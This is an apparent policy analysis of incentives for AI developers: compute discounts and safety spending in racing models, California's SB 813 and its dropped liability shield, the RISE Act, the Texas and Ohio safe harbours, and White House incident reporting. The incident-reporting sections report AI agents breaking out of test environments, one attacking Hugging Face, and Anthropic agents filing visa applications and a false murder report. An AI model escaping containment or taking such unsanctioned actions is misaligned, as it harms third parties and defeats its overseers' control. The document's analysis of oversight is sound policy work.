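Even when discounting one developer's compute is safer than discounting the other's, giving no discount can be safer still. In an example where one developer is twice as productive as the other and the discount halves the price, the safest policy at moderately high θ is to give the discount to the stronger developer. At the highest values of θ, the safest policy is to give no discount.

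### Why backing the careful developer can backfire

The fourth claim supports government help for the developer that takes safety most seriously only when the difference between developers is very large and only the winner can cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive, meaning that it thinks *A* is low. In their example, the true value of *A* is 10. One developer knows this, and the other believes *A* is higher. If the second developer's estimate is far too high, it thinks safety is trivially easy and would spend its discount badly, so the subsidy should go to the safety-conscious developer. If the two beliefs are closer, subsidising the overconfident developer can be safer.

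The paper explains the mechanism most clearly for another kind of caution, in which one developer expects to lose more from a disaster (a higher *d*). The less cautious developer responds more strongly to competition. If the cautious one gets cheap compute, its rival falls behind and cuts safety to catch up, and the cautious developer may be unable to offset this with extra spending. If the less cautious one gets the discount instead, it has a lead and can compete less hard, while the cautious one gives up less safety to compete than its rival would. The discount therefore often does more good when it goes to the less cautious developer.

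This is a problem for any plan to reward a laboratory for its reputation. Developers differ in how seriously they take safety, but a government would find it hard to tell whether a particular developer differs enough from the others to fall in the favourable case. The result applies to developers that value safety only because a disaster would harm them. A developer that cared only about safety would spend the whole discount on it.

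### A discount with a safety condition

In all four results, the government changes the price of compute and the developer chooses freely how to respond. Under a common safety standard, a developer would get the discount only if it met the standard. Jensen and colleagues suggest this kind of contract for future research but do not model it. Their equations are enough to work out an example, but the example extends their model and is not one of their findings.

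Take the steep case again, in which half-price compute for everyone raised the chance of a disaster to 20 per cent. Now the government gives the discount only to a developer whose odds of causing no disaster are at least 19 to one, and it can measure those odds perfectly. With a rival that has joined, a developer faces these choices:

| Choice | Expected payoff, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
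| Join: half price, meets the standard | 34.2% |
| Stay out: full price, ignores the standard | 32.3% |
| Meet the standard at full price | 30.0% |
| Cheat: half price, secretly ignores the standard | 36.6% |

The developer joins. It would also join if its rival carried on as it had before the offer, since its payoff would then be 26.6 per cent of the prize instead of 24.9. When both developers join, the chance of a disaster falls to just under 10 per cent, half the chance under the unconditional discount. The public cost is about 6 per cent of the prize for each developer in both cases. The developers are also better off, because each gains from the other's lower risk. Under the unconditional discount, each gets 24.2 per cent of the prize, slightly less than before compute became cheaper.

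A developer that can fake compliance gains a little over 2 per cent of the prize by doing so, as the last row of the table shows. The bargain therefore works only if the expected penalty for faking is larger than that gain.

The wording of the condition matters as much as the size of the discount. If the government had instead required developers to double their safety compute, the condition would change nothing in the steep case, because developers do that anyway when the price halves. A disaster would still become more likely. The condition in the example works because it sets a level of safety, which forces each developer to limit performance to what it can make safe. Each developer then uses about a quarter less compute for performance than it did at full price.

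Gan finds a similar weakness in rules about inputs. In a model of a race between three labs, raising the share of compute that each lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The model imposes the safety share rather than subsidising it, but a subsidy tied to the same share would leave labs equally free to speed up.

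Inputs are easier to check than results. No test can establish that a system has only a 5% chance of causing a disaster, so a real standard would have to use dangerous-capability tests, security audits and similar evidence. Even checking inputs has limits. Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, and genuine safety research sometimes makes models more capable. A developer could therefore report work as safety research even if it also helps the developer win.

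The closest formal treatment of a conditional reward is an older paper, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). It finds that rewarding developers that follow safety measures can, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping it safe. Punishing unsafe developers can slow them down, but it can also reduce innovation through over-regulation.

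### The assumptions that matter most

The first claim depends on whether θ is above or below α/β, and Jensen and colleagues do not estimate any of the three. They have good experimental grounds for assuming that performance grows with compute at a steady rate. For safety they rely on a few benchmark results, including a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow. These benchmarks mostly measure everyday behaviour, and the risk of the disasters in the model may change with compute quite differently. It is therefore unknown whether a general subsidy would raise or lower that risk.

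The model also assumes that a developer can buy as much compute as it can pay for, and it has a single round of choices with no timing, so it leaves out the value of getting power early. Developers cannot enter or leave the race in the model, so a subsidy cannot attract a new competitor.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Extra resources may improve safety in markets with few firms, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where Dziuda suggests limiting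 the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A compute subsidy might therefore be safe with three developers but dangerous with ten, even if θ stayed the same.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the single round with a race in which two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the danger of getting ahead of that knowledge is low, the firms race. If it is high, holding back at the safety threshold is an equilibrium and racing is not, even without a government. If the danger is intermediate, either can happen, so firms may race only because each expects the other to. Holding back is harder when firms can hide their newest systems, since one can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. A compute discount that required developers to disclose unreleased models could therefore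 make restraint easier to sustain and help the government check compliance.

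## California's SB 813 and the liability shield it lost

Most American tort law is state law, so a state government largely decides when people can sue AI developers, though it has few chips or power plants to offer them. In 2025 California's legislature took up SB 813, a bill that would have shielded developers from injury claims over models that a private body had certified. The bill became law on 9 September 2026 without the shield.

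### Certification in return for a safe harbour

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes this kind of exchange in detail. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become one of its certifiers. His plan has seven steps:

1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private bodies that write safety and security standards. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from industry.
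2. A developer decides whether to join, and chooses among the licensed bodies.
3. The body certifies a developer that meets its standards, and audits it once a year.
4. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, which means that nobody can sue it in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The safe harbour does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
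6. The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that stops complying.
7. The commission audits each private body before renewing its licence, and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

The safe harbour prevents pensioners from suing a certified company if a swindler uses its chatbot to defraud them, but it does not prevent strangers from suing if a model escapes from the company's own test environment and defrauds them. It would therefore not cover the earlier example of a computer worm let loose by a developer's researchers. It also would not cover claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes.

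Ball also offers weaker versions. The full safe harbour could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500m of property damage. For larger incidents, developers would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Or a presumption could replace the safe harbour and cover every tort claim. He expects some developers might then decline to join.

### The argument for a shield against misuse claims

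Ball argues mainly by comparing AI with the telephone and electricity networks. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would expect a power company to pay for a customer's misuse of electricity. These technologies have so many uses that society deals with their misuse through statutes and regulation. Intelligence has even more uses. Liability for negligence depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and Ball doubts that courts could say which misuses of a general intelligence were unforeseeable.

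He also objects to how lawsuits work in practice. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. A person harmed by Manus would have found Anthropic the easiest target, even if Anthropic had contributed little to the harm. A jury could also find almost any open release of model weights careless, because a developer that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions.

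Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few precedents to guide companies. If safety standards are left to the courts, the first real ones for frontier AI might come from a jury with no expertise in the subject, in whichever case happens to reach trial. Ball thinks one bad ruling could set American developers back by more than a month in their competition with China.

Ball's comparison with telephones supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. Many of the industries with this protection are, as he notes, among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas developers would join his scheme by choice. AI developers can also do more about misuse than a power company can. Ball lists monitoring use for illicit requests and making models resistant to manipulation among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. His complaint about uncertainty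 is more persuasive, since under a published standard a company knows before any harm occurs what it has to do.

### SB 813 in its first year

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill changed its certifiers, its supervising agency and its reward several times:

| Version | Who would check AI systems | What a developer gained in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private bodies designated by the Attorney General | Affirmative defence |
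| May 2025 | The same | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) designated by a new state commission | Nothing |
| July 2026 | Auditors and IVOs, using two tiers of standards | Audit counts as evidence |
| Signed September 2026 | IVOs designated by the Government Operations Agency | Audit counts as evidence |

The March 2025 version of the bill called the certifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs). The Attorney General would have designated them for three years at a time. If a model was certified by an MRO at the time of an injury, the defendant would have had an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The law firm Pillsbury called this defence "powerful".

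SB 813's liability shield went much further than Ball's plan. It covered harm from a developer's own mistakes as well as from misuse by others, even if the developer had been reckless. It also protected companies that deployed a certified model. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff concluded in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that the bill gave near-total immunity. They imagined a company that noticed serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but put the cars on the road anyway, and one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the developer. Under Ball's plan, the family could still have sued the company, because only certified developers get the safe harbour.

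Consumer groups and industry opposed the bill for different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued that courts could already take compliance with a good standard into account, and that injured people should not lose their claims because of a bad one. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity jointly asked McNerney to remove the shield. TechNet, a technology trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the Attorney General lacked technical expertise, that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the bill kept industry out of the MROs.

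The bill's registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter for it, according to Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025). The committee listed no frontier developer on either side. These companies stood to gain most from the shield but did not publicly campaign for it, and trade associations opposed the bill even though it offered their industry near-immunity. This suggests that developers did not value the shield enough to overlook the bill's other terms, though it doesn't prove they would have refused certification once it existed.

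### When the shield went, and who asked

The bill lost the shield in two stages. In response to the objections, McNerney agreed at the Judiciary Committee's hearing on 29 April 2025 to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers. A company that deployed a certified model carelessly could therefore again be sued. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none.

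According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could defeat the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Committee staff warned that the presumption might lead to more lawsuits and make them more complicated, with each day in court costing about $10,500. The committee held the bill on 23 May, and it made no further progress that year.

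McNerney removed the presumption in his amendments of 5 January 2026. The bill's official digest described it in May 2025, but the digest of the amended version, which Legilist's *SB 813* reproduces, does not. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) also lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions, although a paragraph on costs, carried over from the year before, still refers to the presumption.

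The floor analysis and the bill's recorded history don't show who asked for this second change or why. Consumer lawyers and advocacy groups had asked for the shield's removal the previous spring, so they are the most likely influence. The committee holding the bill had also been worried about the presumption. It released the bill on 22 January, 17 days after the amendments, and the Senate passed it 31 to 7 five days later. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered near-immunity, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

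The amendments also replaced MROs with IVOs and moved the power to designate them from the Attorney General to a new state commission. By June the commission's role had expanded to include setting minimum standards, for checking that a system complied with state law, and advanced safety standards, for systems that went well beyond what the law required.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records amendments that McNerney accepted on 1 July in response to feedback from interested groups. One provided that an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This gave the bill a legal effect again, but only the weakest of the four grades of protection. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows three more rounds of amendments in August. The final text contains neither the commission nor its two tiers of standards.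 On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed with no votes against.

### What the law does

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives most of the work to California's Government Operations Agency. Its main terms are these:

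- No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state.
- By 1 January 2028 the agency must set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.
- An IVO can charge the company it assesses at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.
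- Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding.
- Failure to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. This gives a role to industry, which had complained in 2025 that it would have too little say.

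Under the final law, the state approves auditors, but the law does not provide for certifying AI models. Earlier versions required the private auditors to certify models that passed and decertify those that failed. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. A developer can still advertise that an IVO assessed its model, which may matter to customers, but it cannot claim that California approved the model.

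The evidence clause adds little to this, because it mostly restates the usual American rule. The clause covers any audit "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" and does not require an IVO to perform the audit. A developer could therefore hire another auditor to apply the same standard and rely on the same clause in court, so the benefit is hardly limited to developers that use an IVO. The clause may not always help the developer, because a plaintiff can also use an audit that found serious problems.

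### AB 1405 and the groups behind both bills

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers AI auditors in general, while SB 813 covers a smaller group with state-recognised expertise. Under AB 1405 as proposed in 2025, auditors would have to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before performing audits required by state law. Companies could look up enrolled auditors in a central register, and people could report an auditor's misconduct.

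In June 2026 the two legislators announced that they would amend their bills to work together, according to *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 would provide the register of auditors, and SB 813 would provide the standards they applied. For a time, SB 813 was to take effect only if AB 1405 became law, but the final text of SB 813 drops that condition.

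The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, backed both bills. SB 813's other supporters included Fathom, Oakland Privacy and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. By July 2026, the consumer lawyers and advocacy groups that had fought the shield were no longer registered as opponents of the bill. TechNet was still registered as an opponent, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it. Both groups also signed a joint letter against AB 1405. Removing the shield therefore seems to have won over or quietened the groups that spoke for victims, without winning over industry.

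A register of auditors is most useful if someone is required to hire them. The Assembly committee found that none of several recent California bills proposing mandatory AI audits had become law with that requirement intact. Federal law could create the demand instead, since a draft bill from June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year.

### What each grade of protection is worth

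An invented example shows how much the lost shield might have mattered to a developer. Suppose a model could cause $1bn of harm, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the victims sue. If they sue, there is a 40 per cent chance that they prove negligence and recover everything. The developer's expected liability is then

$1bn × 0.02 × 0.40 = $8m a year.

The audit that earns the legal protection costs $3m a year.

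| Legal effect of the audit | Chance that victims prove negligence | Expected liability | Saving | Saving minus audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $8m | $0 | −$3m |
| Evidence only | 35% | $7m | $1m | −$2m |
| Rebuttable presumption | 15% | $3m | $5m | +$2m |
| Immunity | No claim possible | $0 | $8m | +$5m |

On these figures, a developer would pay for the audit to get a presumption or immunity, but not to get the evidence clause that California enacted. The presumption is worth the cost of the audit only if it cuts the victims' chance of proving negligence to 25 per cent or less. The presumption in the May 2025 version might not have cut it that far, because any admissible evidence that the court found contrary could overcome it. If it had cut the chance only to 30 per cent, it would have saved the developer $2m, which is $1m less than the audit cost.

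The scope of the protection matters as much as its strength. Ball's safe harbour covers only misuse by customers, so if that misuse made up half of the expected liability, the safe harbour would save at most $4m. That is less than the presumption saves in the table, even though a safe harbour gives stronger protection against the claims it covers.

Even immunity would save a developer less than a demanding standard costs. In the earlier example, compliance and a month's delay cost a developer $100m, more than 12 times what immunity saves here. Liability protection of this size can persuade a developer to accept an audit, but not to hold back a finished model for a month. The protection would be worth more if courts awarded larger sums against AI developers or victims sued more often.

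Smaller companies gain less from liability protection because a court can't collect $1bn from a developer with $200m. Such a developer's expected liability is only $1.6m a year, so it would not pay $3m for an audit even in exchange for immunity. Liability protection therefore appeals most to developers with a lot of money to lose, unlike early access to power, which tends to appeal most to those without alternatives.

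Immunity also rewards carelessness. A careful developer with half the chance of a lawsuit and a 20 per cent chance of losing it would have an expected liability of $2m, so no protection would be worth a $3m audit. A careless developer with a 4 per cent chance of a lawsuit and a 60 per cent chance of losing it would gain $24m from immunity. It would gain much less from a presumption that victims could rebut with the developer's own records. If those records kept its chance of losing at 50 per cent, the presumption would be worth $4m.

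### The case against the shield, and the replies

The Judiciary Committee's staff shared the concern that immunity gives developers little reason to do more than a standard requires. A company that deployed a certified model would even have a reason not to look for dangers, because harm from a danger it knew about could count as intentional misconduct instead of an accident.

Ball's plan partly answers this objection. Yearly audits would replace some of the pressure from lawsuits, and a developer that recklessly ignored a known danger would lose its protection. But the exception for recklessness still gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, since a developer that never discovers a danger is harder to accuse of ignoring it. A certifier could reduce this problem by requiring developers to search for new dangers and disclose what they find. The 2025 versions of SB 813 would have required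 each organization applying to be a certifier to explain how it would get developers to disclose the risks they detected.

Injured people may also end up with nothing. Under immunity, victims in the example lose $8m a year in expected compensation. If every harm leads to a lawsuit, expected harm is $20m a year, and victims now bear $12m of it. Under immunity they would bear all of it, so certification would have to prevent at least 40 per cent of the harm to leave them no worse off as a group. Under the presumption, it would have to prevent about 29 per cent.

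Ball replies that lawsuits compensate people badly, because only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. If so, the 40 per cent falls to 20. He contrasts this with the federal programme for vaccine injuries, which pays an estimated 85 per cent of its money to victims without a tort suit. But his own seven steps include no compensation fund. Adding one, paid for by certified developers, would answer the objection better than pointing to the cost of lawyers, although it would reduce what developers gained from joining.

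The committee's staff also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Ball expected this problem, and his main safeguard gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. If a model causes a major harm after its certifier supervised it poorly, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer it certified then loses its liability protection. Ball also suggests barring people who recently worked in the frontier AI industry from certifiers' boards, limiting the proportion of such people on certifiers' staff, and making employees sell their shares in AI companies.

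The threat of revocation is weakest against a lenient certifier that covers most of the industry, which is where the commission most needs it. Revoking that certifier's licence would expose many developers at once, including careful ones, so a government that wanted its AI industry to keep growing might hesitate. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. Smaller penalties, such as fines on certifiers, would be easier to use. SB 813 now relies on a ban on fees that depend on results and on conflict-of-interest rules. An IVO still has an incentive to please clients so that they hire it again, as auditors do in other industries.

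Another objection is that AI safety standards are too immature to settle what counts as reasonable care. The joint industry letter against AB 1405 described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures or rules for auditors' conduct. In August 2026, the software trade association BSA still called a state framework for IVOs premature. Ball replies that somebody has to write the first standards, and that competing specialist bodies would revise them faster than courts or a single regulator could.

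His reply is a good reason to start writing standards, but a weaker one to give them legal force immediately. Under immunity, a bad standard protects every developer that meets it until somebody changes it. If the standard is only evidence, a jury can decide that it was inadequate. California's clause therefore suits an immature field better than the original shield did, even though it gives developers little reason to pay for an audit. The legislature could raise the reward once auditors have a track record, but if the agency uses all the time it has to set its criteria, the first annual reports from IVOs will not arrive before 2029.

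## Legal protection in return for disclosure

SB 813 depends on auditors that California has yet to approve. A government can offer legal protection sooner if it asks for something that needs no certifier, such as publishing facts about a model, following existing guidance or reporting accidents. These conditions are less of a burden on developers than certification, but developers can often meet them without making their models any safer.

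### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would give developers immunity from civil lawsuits over errors that an AI product makes while a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Learned professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, have specialised training and owe their clients a professional duty of care.

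In return, a developer would have to provide three kinds of document:

- A model card, which describes the training data, the intended uses, the tests and their results, and the model's limitations.
- A model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer could black out trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, but would have to justify this in writing.
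- Clear guidance for professionals on how the product is known to fail and what it is suitable for.

The developer would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

Suppose a radiologist uses an AI product to read scans and it misses a patient's tumour. The developer had disclosed in the model card that the product misses one tumour in ten. Under the bill, the patient could sue the radiologist, who remains responsible for the diagnosis, but not the developer. If the patient had uploaded the scan to the same product at home, the developer would have no immunity, because no professional was involved. The bill also would not protect the developer whose computer worm escaped from a test environment.

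The bill relies on professionals to use what developers disclose to choose safer products. A radiologist who has to pay for missed tumours has a good reason to read the model card and choose a product that misses fewer, so developers would have to compete on accuracy. This works less well if the hospital chose the product, or if every product on the market has the same fault. The bill sets no maximum error rate, so a developer that disclosed that its product misses one tumour in three would get the same immunity. Professionals also have little reason to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because that danger falls on people who are not their clients.

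Large developers already publish model cards for most new models, so the bill would partly reward them for what they do anyway. Publishing the specification would require more of them. But a developer with embarrassing instructions in its specification could keep them secret by giving up the immunity, so the public would learn least about the models that most need scrutiny.

The Senate did not vote on the bill before its intended start date, 1 December 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Another senator would then have to reintroduce it, because Lummis did not seek re-election.

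### Protection for following a framework

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is at most $200,000.

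The act's safe harbour refers to the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage the risks of AI, but sets no threshold for compliance. Following it is not enough to earn the protection, because the company must also discover its own violation. A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's framework or another recognised one. It can also escape liability if it discovers the violation through testing or feedback from others.

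Texas therefore rewards companies for looking for problems, whereas the original version of SB 813 gave them a reason not to look. But a company doesn't have to publish what it finds or tell the state. The reward is also small, since a developer that spent $20m on compliance, as in the earlier example, would have to avoid 100 of the largest penalties to recover its money. Most of the bans apply only to intentional conduct, so a developer with no such intent already has little to fear. The safe harbour doesn't affect private lawsuits, because injured people sue under other laws.

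Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives businesses an affirmative defence against tort claims that they failed to take reasonable precautions against a data breach. To qualify, a business must have had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the FedRAMP rules for cloud services. Hospitals and banks can rely on the federal security rules that already apply to them. Customers can still sue for breach of contract.

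Two features of the Ohio act would suit AI. First, the standard for an adequate programme depends on the size of the business, its resources and the sensitivity of its data, so a small firm need not match a bank's programme. Second, when the publisher of a framework revises it, businesses have a year to comply with the new version or lose the defence. This deadline partly answers the objection that a safe harbour freezes safety practice at the level current when it was written.

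Utah, Connecticut and Iowa have since passed similar laws, but there is little evidence that Ohio's act changed anything. Businesses do not register to use the defence, so nobody can count how many adopted a framework because of it. Many would have adopted one anyway, since customers, insurers or federal rules required it. Few published judgments have depended on the defence, because data-breach suits tend to settle or fail on other grounds before a court examines the defendant's precautions. The defence may still reduce what businesses pay in settlements, but the terms are usually private.

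### The demand for incident reports

A model card describes what a developer knew before release. The White House has been trying to find out what goes wrong during testing and after release.

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed similar breakouts, often weeks or months late. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the breakouts became public only because independent researchers had found them first.

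President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. They adopted a charter on 15 October that gives them until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

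Their first case involved Anthropic. During tests between May and August, its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). An agent also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and reported them. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that no official processed the applications and that the agents did not breach any government system.

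The task force responded by demanding that the whole industry report and repair harm, which it called a national security duty and "not optional". It also expected developers to make amends to those affected. Its leaders wrote that delayed notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The statement named no penalty, however, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton said afterwards that mandatory reporting was under consideration. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor had already pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as ways to hold developers accountable. Those laws can make developers pay for harm, but that also gives them a reason to keep incidents quiet.

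### Who would get the relief

At a meeting on 12 November the task force turned to reducing that threat. Reports of the meeting disagree about which companies would benefit.

Officials discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to a Reuters report based on an administration statement and carried by CNA as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Michael's progress on reporting standards for AI developers was a separate item. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for victims, in which agencies would not take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

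An unnamed official gave Bloomberg a broader account. According to Shorouk News' Arabic report of that account, *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, goes further and describes leniency for AI companies whose own models carry out attacks.

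Relief for victims is the better documented of these. An AI company can also be a victim if hackers break into its systems, so Bloomberg's account may describe the same policy. Relief for a developer whose agent attacked somebody else would be a much larger concession, and the administration's statement, as Reuters reported it, does not mention one. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the statement also does not specify whether reporting would be voluntary or which industries would have to report. Reuters reported no decisions or timetable.

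A bank that took reasonable precautions but fell victim to a new kind of attack has done little wrong, and other banks need to know about the attack quickly. Shielding the bank from liability in return for disclosure therefore does the public little harm. The developer of the attacking agent also has information that others need, but it may have caused the harm by testing the agent carelessly, and shielding it removes part of the pressure to test properly.

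### What agency relief leaves in place

The task force can urge agencies to hold back, but each agency decides what it will enforce. Only weeks earlier, the FTC had been preparing for possible legal action against AI companies over product safety, and its chairman helps lead the task force. A 12-month pause might also only postpone a penalty, since federal agencies generally have five years to seek one.

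Prosecution is a separate concern for developers considering disclosure. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in October, whose work includes guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and judging companies' compliance measures, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Before recommending disclosure, a developer's lawyers would want to see how that guidance treats companies that come forward.

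Injured people can still sue a developer that has been granted relief from agencies' penalties. They may have to show that the developer was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), negligence is harder to prove while norms for AI safety are still emerging. An incident report could help them prove it. The law professor Anat Lior adds that a court can sometimes infer fault from what happened, as when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the inside of the model.

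Congress could bar such suits by statute. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects to a Senate proposal to limit both technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them.

The four bargains differ in what the company provides and in who can still take it to court:

| Bargain | What the company does | What it is protected from | Who can still act |
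|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (proposed) | Publishes a model card, a specification and known failures | Lawsuits over errors in professional use | Consumers and bystanders |
| Texas | Finds its own violation and follows a risk framework | Penalties under the state's AI act | Anyone with a claim under another law |
| Ohio | Runs a security programme that matches a framework | Tort claims over data breaches | Customers with contract claims, regulators |
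| Agency relief (reported) | Reports an incident | Federal agencies' penalties, for 12 months | Injured people, states, prosecutors |

Ohio's law promotes safety most directly, because a business must run a security programme to qualify for the defence. The RISE Act would give careful customers information they could use before any harm occurred. Incident reports come too late for the first victim, but they can help protect later ones and may reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

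### When a developer would report

A hypothetical example shows how much legal relief a developer would need to report an incident. During a test, a developer's agent breaks into another company's computers, and nobody outside the developer knows. If the incident becomes public, agencies will fine the developer $10m and lawsuits will cost it $30m. The chance that somebody else discovers the incident is 40 per cent, so staying silent has an expected cost of 0.4 × $40m = $16m.

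| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | $40m | $16m |
| No agency fines for anyone | $30m | $12m |
| No agency fines for those who report | $30m | $16m |
| The same, plus a $50m penalty for hiding an incident | $30m | $36m |
| No agency fines for those who report, and the report stays confidential | $12m | $16m |

Relief from agency penalties alone doesn't persuade a developer to report, because most of the cost of reporting comes from lawsuits. Giving relief to every developer encourages less reporting than reserving it for those that report, because it also lowers the legal costs that developers face if they stay silent.

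Relief works better when combined with a penalty for concealment. Without relief, the penalty has to exceed $60m before the developer reports, and relief lowers that threshold to $35m. October's threat and November's relief could therefore have reinforced each other if the threat had included a specific amount. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants a legal duty to report, backed by power to investigate.

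Either kind of rule needs a definition of the incidents it covers. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later a reportable incident still has no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If the definition is vague, a developer can decide that an embarrassing incident doesn't qualify.

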